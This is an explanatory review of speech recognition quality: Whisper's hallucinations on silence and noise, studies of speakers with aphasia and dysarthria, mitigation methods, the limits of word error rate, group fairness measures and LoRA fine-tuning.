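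Whisper's encoder output contains information that speech is missing. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use this output to tell which non-speech clips led to invented text (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The problem is therefore at least partly in how the decoder uses that information.

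### How Whisper's safeguards fail

Each of the rules that OpenAI added to reduce errors in long recordings has a gap.

| Safeguard | Rule | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| No-speech probability | Treat the window as silent if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1 | A stock phrase made of likely words |
| Average log probability | Decode again if it is below −1 | Any fluent, predictable sentence |
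| Compression ratio | Decode again if the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4 | An invented sentence that appears once |
| Higher temperature | Add randomness in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, on each new attempt | A different invented sentence |

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Suppose the decoder writes "thanks for watching" over a humming fridge, with probabilities of 30%, 90% and 90% for the three words. The average log probability is about −0.5, so the software accepts the text. It would do so even if the no-speech probability were 95%, because the silence rule requires both a high no-speech probability and a low average log probability. OpenAI combined the two conditions because the no-speech probability alone was unreliable.

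Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts during decoding and was meant to reduce loops. Barański and colleagues tested it on short clips of speech with other sounds added before or after. Increasing the candidates from one to five raised the share of recordings with detected hallucinations from 19.5% to 28.2%. By their breakdown, loops stayed at about 15% of recordings, while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. Beam search looks for the most probable text overall, and stock phrases are very probable.

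Some companies run Whisper without these rules. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no settings for the no-speech, compression or log-probability thresholds.

### Recordings with no speech in them

Silence and noise give the cleanest measurement, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) uses such audio for this reason. Even so, published rates for the same model, Whisper large-v3, differ widely:

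| Study | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Mixed non-speech test set | 86.9% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of everyday sounds | 89.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 clips of city sounds | 99.97% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues counted any output at all, even a full stop, while Barański and colleagues ignored output without letters or numbers. Whisper wrote something for all 42 of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained words. The software also mattered, since Barański and colleagues used OpenAI's package with most of its default settings.

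Some of this text would be harmless. In Wang and colleagues' test, 55% of the clips came out as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. But a few of the outputs Barański and colleagues collected were obscene threats.

The length of a recording, as well as its sound, affects whether Whisper invents text. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to fixed lengths. Whisper invented text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at 30 seconds, and it often invented different text for the same sound. The rate was highest for very short and very long clips, where most of the invented text was stock phrases.

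The team then added non-speech sounds to 80 clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed perfectly. One second of added sound led to detected hallucinations in 0.3% of recordings, ten seconds in 12% and 30 seconds in 45%. Silence led to hallucinations nearly as often as noise did (17% against 21% overall). A long pause could therefore trigger invented text even in a quiet room.

### The Careless Whisper study

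Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 study of Black and white Americans, and her colleagues tested this on people with aphasia, who often pause while searching for words. They used interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia and some without, from a research collection called AphasiaBank. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments, mostly about a sentence long, and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

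Text that Whisper invents tends to change between runs, so Koenecke and colleagues compared its transcripts of the same recordings from April and May. They picked out segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the human reference, then checked them by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper's April transcript added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

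They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. Among segments matched on characteristics such as age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These rates are probably too low, because the method missed any invented sentence that was identical in both runs, as a stock phrase might well be. The team also left out text in the wrong language.

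Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 hallucinated transcripts harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address. When one speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The 38% figure depends on the researchers' categories of harm, but readers could easily believe many of these additions, such as an invented illness.

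#### How much do pauses explain?

Pauses and other stretches without a voice made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% from the comparison group. In a statistical model that included both pauses and aphasia, longer pauses significantly raised the chance of a hallucination, and aphasia had a weaker, borderline effect.

However, pauses only weakly predicted invented text. Among people with aphasia, they took up 42.4% of the time in segments with invented text and 40.6% in the others, compared with 16.2% and 15.4% in the comparison group. In the team's model, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, which is less than the difference in odds between the two groups.

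The same researchers found a wider gap in a later study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They ran longer segments from AphasiaBank through six commercial services and confirmed 56 hallucinations, all by Whisper, 53 of them in the speech of people with aphasia. The hallucinations affected about 1.2% of the aphasia segments and 0.2% of the others, although the researchers reviewed only some of the transcripts by hand. Editing the recordings, for instance by adding silence, produced 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for the comparison group. These transcripts date from October 2023, so the results are for a version of the service that is now three years old.

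#### The retest

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI updated it. Only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from people with aphasia. Some would have disappeared anyway, because hallucinations vary from run to run. But judging by the totals, about 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both April and May, so the fall to 12 is strong evidence that Whisper had improved. The team also found one new hallucination in a sample of 250 segments from the whole collection.

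The team ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That test favoured the competitors, because the team had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. Mei and colleagues provide better support for the team's conclusion, since they looked for hallucinations in all six services.

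### Other recognisers and harder recordings

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, compared 20 models on recordings from many settings, using up to 1,000 examples of each. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the reference and decided whether it contained a hallucination. Whisper large-v3 had these results:

| Recordings | Word error rate | Transcripts with a hallucination |
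|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Speech in homes | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |

The hallucination rate rose with a collection's statistical distance from audiobooks (a correlation of 0.91). The medical consultations and the court hearings had almost the same word error rate, but hallucinations were more than three times as common in the hearings.

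These rates probably include some severe mishearings, because GPT-4o mini compared texts without access to the audio. One supposed hallucination was "How much is the tail?" where the speaker had said "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", and "tail" could easily be a mishearing of "patel". Counting mishearings as hallucinations may also explain why a version of wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-writing decoder, had a rate of 22.7% on the meetings, more than twice Whisper's. Two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a human judge agreed with GPT-4o mini 60% of the time.

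Human annotators who listened to the audio found hallucinations in transcripts from both Whisper and other recognisers. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls and picked 3,611 short clips on which the systems disagreed most. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 23.8% of the clips, large-v2 in 43.8%, and Nvidia's Canary-1B and Parakeet v2 in about 34% each. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of large-v2, had the lowest rate, 21.4%. Because the clips were unusually hard, these figures are a poor guide to how often users will come across invented text.

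All seven systems invented 13 of the same phrases, including "you", "okay" and "thank you". GPT-4o mini rated hallucinations as severe if they changed or contradicted the meaning. It gave that rating to more than a quarter of the hallucinations from large-v3 and Parakeet, and to more than 38% of those from Canary and large-v2.

Newer recognisers built around language models have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech, tested several on noise files that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of them, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also put together the test. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), hallucination rates for Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral were low on parliamentary speeches and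 reached 20% on noisier telephone calls.

*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognisers built on large language models that translate speech without being asked, or carry out an instruction heard in the recording instead of transcribing it. If a nurse dictated "summarise the patient's history", such a system might produce a summary. The paper's test examples were chosen because the models had failed on them, so they don't show how common these errors are.

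### Removing invented text

The simplest remedy is to keep non-speech audio away from the recogniser with a voice activity detector, a small program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Barański and colleagues used a detector called Silero to cut Whisper's word error rate on their mixtures of speech and other sounds from 104.8% to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the transcripts instead cut it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods cut it to 6.5%.

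Both methods can let invented text through or remove real speech. Wang and colleagues report that the detector Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds. A detector may also discard a very quiet voice, such as that of someone with Parkinson's disease. The phrase list can't include "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people often say it.

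Automatic hallucination detectors are not reliable enough to replace a human check. On the HALAS test clips, the best detector for Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, and 54% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. It used the decoder's internal signals, without a reference transcript, and did better than two language models that were given the correct text.

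#### Changing the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that cause it to invent text. Each layer has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. The team switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and found that three of the 20 mattered most. Switching off all three reduced the share of city-sound clips with invented text from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the error rate on clean audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%.

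They then trained only those heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, invented text for 15.5% of the clips and had an error rate of 2.2% on the audiobooks. Training the whole decoder the same way eliminated nearly all hallucinations but raised the error rate on speech to 100%.

Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted the encoder's signals while the model was running, without retraining Whisper. This cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

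A model can do well on silence simply because it writes less. Zolkepli tested this with a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. The model wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But when a voice actually said one of the common phrases, it transcribed the phrase correctly 41% of the time, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a word or phrase was deliberately repeated, which is a serious fault for people who stutter. Wang and colleagues checked Calm-Whisper's accuracy only on audiobooks, which would not reveal this kind of loss.

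To fix this, Zolkepli trained large-v3 on both silence and synthetic recordings of people saying the stock phrases. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 83% of the phrases that were actually spoken. On real recordings without speech, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, though many of these clips were in the test because large-v3 had failed on them. Transcription of other languages got worse, with the average character error rate over 58 languages rising from 30.5% to 39.8%. The word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

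The tendency to invent text may also spread through training data. Developers trained several newer systems, including Distil-Whisper and recent Nvidia models, partly on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out suspected hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves a new model with almost no examples in which the correct output is no text, so it still tends to invent some. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test those systems.

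### Whisper in the consulting room

*OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) is an Associated Press investigation, published in October 2024, into Whisper's use in medicine and elsewhere. It is not independent of the Careless Whisper paper, which Hilke Schellmann also co-wrote. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. One researcher had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

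These shares count whole recordings, so they can be far higher than the academic result of 1.4% without contradicting it. An hour-long meeting contains 360 ten-second stretches, so a rate of 1.4% per stretch would mean about five hallucinations an hour. The interviewees' figures are informal counts.

The main medical example was Nabla, whose Whisper-based tool transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where errors could have serious consequences.

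An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in model updates. Nabla, which had fine-tuned its version of Whisper on medical language, acknowledged that Whisper can hallucinate and said it was working on the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but said this could change.

Nabla's tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor can correct a note from memory on the day of the appointment, but if a patient disputes a sentence months later, nobody can check it against the recording.

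The investigation did not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence. Burke and Schellmann note that medical conversations are confidential, which makes such cases hard to find. Their example of an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from Koenecke and colleagues' research recordings, not from a clinic. The article also gave no error rate for Nabla's version of the model, which might hallucinate more or less often than the one the researchers tested.

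Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read Whisper's captions often can't compare them with what they remember hearing, as doctors can with a note. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs Gallaudet University's Technology Access Program, told the reporters that these readers have no way to identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text".

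## What the word error rate leaves out

A five-word sentence that the system invents adds as much to the word error rate as five missing uses of "the". The measure is still useful because anyone can easily recompute it, and a system that gets half the words wrong is almost always worse than one that gets one in twenty wrong. It is less reliable for choosing between two good systems, or for judging how well a system transcribes people who make up a small part of the test.

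### How an average can improve while some speakers lose

Suppose 100 people dictate the same number of words to two recognisers. Recogniser A has an error rate of 5% for 95 of them and 50% for the other five, who have slurred speech. Its average is 7.25% (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50). Recogniser B has error rates of 4% and 60% for the same groups, so its average is 6.8%. A leaderboard would put B first, although the five people with slurred speech would have ten more errors to correct in every 100 words with B.

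B has the lower average error rate only if fewer than one in 11 speakers in the test have slurred speech. The public rankings have no collection devoted to such speakers, so they would favour B.

Averages also hide variation within a group. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) tested five recognisers on Dutch children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. Every system transcribed some recordings from each group perfectly and others very badly, and the median error rate was usually below the average. The paper recommends reporting the median and the standard deviation, which measures spread. The median alone would not have helped in the example above, where it is 5% for A and 4% for B.

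### From wrong words to failed tasks

A tenfold increase in word error rate can turn a product that usually works into one that almost never does. If every word had the same independent chance of being wrong, a four-word command would be transcribed correctly 81% of the time at an error rate of 5% (0.95⁴) and 6% of the time at 50% (0.5⁴). A 20-word text message would be transcribed correctly 36% of the time at 5%, and about once in a million attempts at 50%.

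Real errors cluster, and some do no damage. For Lea and colleagues' participants with severe stutters, the word error rate was far higher than the share of commands that Apple's assistant misinterpreted. The word error rate can also understate the damage. *SeMaScore* (2024) reports one set of transcripts with a word error rate of 27%. A program could identify what the speaker wanted 88% of the time, but the error rate on names and similar items was 49%. An assistant using those transcripts would usually recognize a request to call someone, but would often call the wrong person.

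An entity error rate counts errors only in items such as people, places, dates and amounts. It suits a pharmacy or a call centre, but someone has to mark the entities first. Measuring task success is more direct. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a system could get more words wrong and still understand requests better, and another in which the word error rate was a poor guide to how well people could find the decisions in a meeting transcript. But success at one task doesn't carry over to another.

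### When the wrong word changes the meaning

Suppose a nurse says "do not take the tablets at noon". A recogniser that drops "the" and one that drops "not" each make one error in seven words, a rate of 14%, but only dropping "not" reverses the instruction. The character error rate, which applies the same formula to letters, is also the same for both, because each word has three letters.

Overall, the character error rate matches readers' opinions better than the word error rate does. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), 119 people read a correct transcript beside two machine transcripts and chose the better machine transcript, without hearing the audio. The character error rate matched their choice 86.3% of the time, and the word error rate 75.5%. One likely reason is that the word error rate treats "tablet" and "trumpets" as equally bad substitutes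 for "tablets". These figures cover only the comparisons on which all the readers agreed, about 48% of the total, and all the recordings were audiobooks.

#### Scores based on meaning

Semantic scores use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One such score, SemDist, measures the distance between the list for the reference transcript (r) and the list for the machine's version (h):

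distance = 1 − (r · h) / (|r| |h|)

BERTScore, another semantic score, compares the texts word by word instead. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the best version of SemDist agreed with readers more often than the word error rate did, but its small lead over the character error rate could have been due to chance. The results depended on which language model the researchers used, which of its layers they took the numbers from, and how they averaged them.

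Semantic scores can help with transcripts that have many errors. Two examples from Alsayegh and Masood's tests on dysarthric speech have similar word error rates but very different consequences for a reader:

| What the speaker said | Transcript | Word error rate | BERTScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls. | Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls. | 50% | 57.6 |
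| The misguided souls have lost their way. | The soldiers have lost. | 57% | 35.1 |

Across Alsayegh and Masood's recordings, however, the two measures ranked the transcripts in almost the same order (a rank correlation of −0.95). *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) found that BERTScore better reflected a transcript's usefulness when the errors were trivial, such as a contraction written out in full, but text normalisation removes many of those errors.

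Two sentences can be close in wording and topic but have opposite meanings. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". Most of the team work at Ufonia, whose software phones patients after cataract surgery. Two clinicians compared what patients said with what a recogniser wrote in 298 passages, and judged whether the error would change a reader's understanding of the patient's condition. Semantic scores distinguished dangerous errors from harmless ones better than the word error rate did, but no existing measure did so reliably.

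#### Language models as judges

Ellis and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the errors, using instructions they had refined automatically on other passages. It matched the clinicians' agreed labels on 90% of 50 new passages. The two clinicians' first answers had matched those labels 94% and 80% of the time. This is a good result for a small test, but the model learned the judgement of two people, who had initially disagreed on 21% of all the passages.

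Lu and colleagues object that such judges are expensive and that their scores change with the wording of the instructions. Their alternative, SITAR, is a small model trained on severity grades that a large language model helped assign. Each discrepancy gets a grade of 0 if only the wording differs, 1 if the listener would understand the sentence differently but the outcome would be the same, and 2 if the outcome would change. The worst discrepancy in a transcript largely determines its score, because all the others together add less than a third of a point.

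The nurse's missing "not" would therefore count for more than any number of missing articles. So would transcribing "depart at fifteen" as "depart at fifty", an example Lu and colleagues use to show how one word can change a plan. The grades still depend on someone's judgment of what the speaker wanted to achieve, which is harder to determine for a conversation than for a train booking.

### Captions and the people who read them

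Sushant Kafle and Matt Huenerfauth designed Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE) for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. For each error, ACE estimates how important the correct word was, based on how hard it is to guess from context, and how far the error departs from it in meaning. It combines the two estimates into an impact score. Thirty deaf and hard-of-hearing participants compared pairs of texts with identical word error rates and tended to prefer the text with the better ACE score.

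ACE works less well for television. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) asked 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people to rate captions on short clips. Ratings correlated with the word error rate at −0.36 when captions appeared in blocks and −0.44 when they scrolled. The correlations with the newer ACE2 were stronger, at −0.63 and −0.53, but even the strongest accounts for only about 40% of the variation in ratings between clips.

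Viewers complained that captions moved too fast, seemed out of sync with the speaker's lips, hid the score of a match or didn't show who was talking. None of these measures covers those problems, and researchers usually delete speaker names and punctuation before calculating the scores. In a pilot study, viewers rated professionally made captions at only 5.3 out of 7, and some reported errors in every clip.

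Canada adopted the word error rate as a standard for television captions but withdrew the rule in 2016, after it became clear that live broadcasts couldn't meet the targets. It then proposed testing a version of NER, a measure also used in the United Kingdom, in which people grade errors by hand. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) compares NER, ACE2 and the word error rate with the experience of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, and describes NER as by far the most labour-intensive of the three.

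### Four ways to state a gap

Researchers can express the disparity between two groups as the difference in error rates, the ratio between them, the error rate of the worst-served group, or the share of speakers whose error rate exceeds a threshold. The table shows all four measures for recognisers A and B, and for a recogniser C with error rates of 12% for the 95 speakers and 18% for the five.

| Measure | A (5% and 50%) | B (4% and 60%) | C (12% and 18%) |
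|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 7.25% | 6.8% | 12.3% |
| Difference | 45 points | 56 points | 6 points |
| Ratio | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Worst group | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Speakers above 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

C ranks best by the difference, the ratio and the worst group, but last by the average and the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% would reverse its result, because none of C's users would then exceed it. A threshold is useful only if evidence shows that transcripts become unusable at about that point.

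The same disagreement appears in real results. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine systems on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of recordings of American speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every system.

| System | Best-served group | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3% (white) | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| IBM Granite Speech 8B | 5.3% (Pacific Islander) | 12.1% | 6.8 | 2.3 |
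| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% (white) | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.3% (Asian) | 10.2% | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Wav2vec 2.0 is the fairest of the four by the ratio, although it gets about two words in five wrong for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity". When they blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio fell for all nine systems, meaning that they all counted as fairer on damaged audio. They recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside a relative measure.

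#### Choosing the reference group

The difference in error rate between groups also depends on which group is the reference. Patel and colleagues tried both the group with the lowest error rate and a "norm" group of native Dutch-speaking adults. They tested a small version of Whisper on people talking to a machine, before and after fine-tuning it on recordings of Dutch adults.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
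|---|---|---|
| Average error rate of the five speaker groups | 55.7% | 48.6% |
| Average gap from the best group | 18.9 points | 13.7 points |
| Average gap from the norm group | 1.6 points | 25.9 points |

Fine-tuning reduced the bias by one measure and made it 16 times larger by the other. This is mostly because the norm group's error rate fell from 54.1% to 22.7%. That group is also an awkward comparison because its recordings are of telephone conversations. Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure with the best group as the reference, but that has the same weakness as the ratio in the previous table. It is safer to look first at each group's own error rate.

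*Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (2024), a study of gender bias in Whisper's Dutch transcripts, counts a difference in error rates as unfair only when it exceeds set bounds. It also gives longer recordings more weight, partly to reduce the effect of hallucinations. This weighting makes the average more stable, but it plays down an error that can matter a great deal to the person affected.

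*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) combines accuracy and fairness in a single leaderboard score. The score mostly follows the word error rate, but one model with a slightly better error rate scored below another because its gaps between groups were larger. Any combined score requires deciding how much accuracy for most people to give up for a given improvement for a few, and leaderboard readers can easily miss that decision.

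### Which listener sets the standard?

How well a recogniser appears to handle an atypical speaker depends on whether its result is compared with its result for typical speakers, with what strangers understand, or with what familiar listeners understand. In Zhang and colleagues' study of five-year-olds, Whisper's error rate for children with hearing aids was 20 points higher than for hearing children, but only 8 to 10 points higher than that of strangers listening to the same recordings.

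Comparing a recogniser's results with those for typical speakers measures how much worse it works for one customer than for another. Comparing it with human strangers sets a low standard when someone's speech is hard to follow. If strangers miss 80% of a person's words, a recogniser that also misses 80% matches their performance but is still useless to that person. Strangers' scores also depend on the test, since Fok and colleagues' listeners did better once they knew what kind of sentence to expect.

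Relatives and carers set the highest standard, because what they understand shows that the speech can be understood. They may also rely on the speaker's face, habits and likely topics, so a recogniser with only the audio might never match them. Few studies have measured this. Until more do, the best main comparison is the result for typical speakers, since that is what other users of the same product get.

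### How many speakers are enough?

Studies of atypical speech often have between eight and 30 speakers. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number needed in each group:

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

δ is the gap to be detected, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and the two z values set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a missed gap. With the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, each group needs about 35 people. A gap of 5 points would need about 140. Very large gaps need far fewer, so small studies can still show that recognisers fail with the least intelligible speakers.

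More recordings of the same people don't solve the problem, because one person's recordings resemble each other. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) warns that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. Uneven numbers of recordings can also distort the average. Suppose nine people with an error rate of 10% record ten clips each, and a tenth person with an error rate of 50% records 110. The average over clips is 32%, while the average over people is 14%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each speaker's results first.

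They also suggest removing speakers with extreme error rates, so that one unusual person doesn't determine a small group's result. This makes sense for isolating the effect of ethnicity, but in a test of whether a product works for everyone, it would remove the people who are most important to find.

### Labels that hide the cause

Studies disagree about whether recognisers do worse with women or with men, and Herron and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers group speakers. They reanalysed Fair-Speech, a dataset with 593 speakers, using three older recognisers. At first, error rates were about twice as high for men as for women, higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, and lower than average for several groups of non-native speakers.

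When Herron and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one respect, the consistent effects of age and gender disappeared. The disadvantage for Black speakers remained in all three systems. The men in the collection were much more likely than the women to be Black, which probably explains much of the gender gap. The systems' errors on Black speakers also explain the odd result for non-native speakers, because they raised the average error rate for native English speakers.

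This casts doubt on one of Ginjala and colleagues' explanations. They found that newer systems had error rates 1.5 to 2.4 times higher for men than for women on Fair-Speech, but almost no gender gap on another collection. They attributed this to differences between men's and women's voices that Fair-Speech's shared prompts revealed. The mix of ethnic groups is a simpler explanation, though Herron and colleagues did not test the same newer systems.

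Broad labels cause similar problems. Herron and colleagues criticise one dataset for an "Asian" dialect category that combines speakers from South and East Asia. Narrower labels are more informative, but each covers fewer speakers. Fair-Speech has two genders, four age bands, seven ethnic groups and three socioeconomic levels, which make 168 combinations. If its speakers were spread evenly, each combination would have three or four. Whisper did worst on one combination of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did better on Native Hawaiians overall than on Black speakers. With so few people in the group, its result could reflect a few individual voices.

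Fair-Speech includes no speakers under 18 or over 65, and has no labels for hearing loss or speech impairment. A recogniser could do well on every fairness measure calculated from it and still be unusable for a deaf teenager or a retiree with Parkinson's disease.

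## Ways to close the gaps

Most remedies train a recogniser on more of the kind of speech it gets wrong, and a few correct the transcript afterwards. A developer can pay for broader training data, but a personal model usually requires its user, who may find speaking tiring, to record dozens or hundreds of sentences.

### Adding the missing speech

The most direct remedy is to include disordered speech in the training data of general-purpose recognisers. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added about 1,000 hours of it when fine-tuning a strong Google recogniser. Although this was less than 1% of the system's training data, errors on disordered speech fell by 33% for prompted sentences and 26% for conversation. Accuracy on standard tests of typical speech did not drop significantly.

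This supports collecting the kinds of speech that are missing instead of more of the same mixture. The eventual user also needs neither a diagnosis nor a recording session. But cutting errors by a third is not enough for everyone. Many people with severe dysarthria start with transcripts that are 60% wrong, which would still be about 40% wrong after that improvement.

Recordings of impaired speech are also slow to gather. Google's Project Euphonia began collecting them in 2019 and had just over 1,400 hours from 1,330 people by August 2021 (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021, *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*).

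### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of recordings. For each recording, the software checks how much probability the model gives to each correct token and combines the results into one number, the loss:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln P(correct token | audio, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the transcript. Suppose a man with dysarthria says "two" so that it sounds like "do", and the model gives "two" a probability of 10%. That token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 60%, the token adds only 0.5.

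The software then calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − η × slope of the loss

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. It has to be small, or the model loses what it already knows.

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, went through this process with 765 recordings of his own voice. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, trained Whisper large-v3 with a learning rate of 0.00004. They set aside 15% of the recordings to watch for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on everything else. They trained on the rest for up to 13 passes and kept the version with the lowest error rate on the set-aside recordings, usually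 from around the tenth pass.

#### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of Whisper large-v3 adjusts all 1.55 billion parameters. This takes a lot of memory and can easily lead to overfitting when the training data is only a few hours of speech. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

Much of the work in a Transformer layer consists of multiplying lists of numbers by a matrix, W. In Whisper's large models, a typical W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or 1.6 million numbers. LoRA adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

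W′ = W + (α / r) B A

A has r rows and 1,280 columns, and B has 1,280 rows and r columns, where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. Condado and Lobo tried ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and chose 8, so A and B together contain 20,480 numbers, about 1% of W. They applied the method to two matrices in every attention layer, one that helps determine which positions the layer draws on and one that determines what it takes from them. Large-v3 has 192 such matrices, so training changed about 3.9 million numbers, 0.25% of the model.

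B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only A and B. Their product can shift a layer's output in only r independent directions, so LoRA can't teach a layer arbitrary new behaviour. It works if adapting to a voice takes only a few kinds of adjustment, which is plausible for a consistent habit such as pronouncing "t" like "d". After training, the software can add the correction to W permanently, without slowing the model, or keep it separate and switch it off to restore the original model.

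Studies disagree about whether LoRA reduces accuracy. Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, found that it did worse than full fine-tuning for one speaker with up to 100 hours of recordings. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* reports that a variant called AdaLoRA made about 23% fewer errors than full fine-tuning on recordings from several hundred people. LoRA's clearer advantage is that it can run on a personal computer.

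### Fine-tuning for a group: the 2025 challenge

The largest public test of group fine-tuning is a contest that the Speech Accessibility Project ran for the Interspeech conference, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). Teams received recordings of 369 people for training and 55 for development. The final ranking used only recordings of 50 other people saying sentences that were not in the training data.

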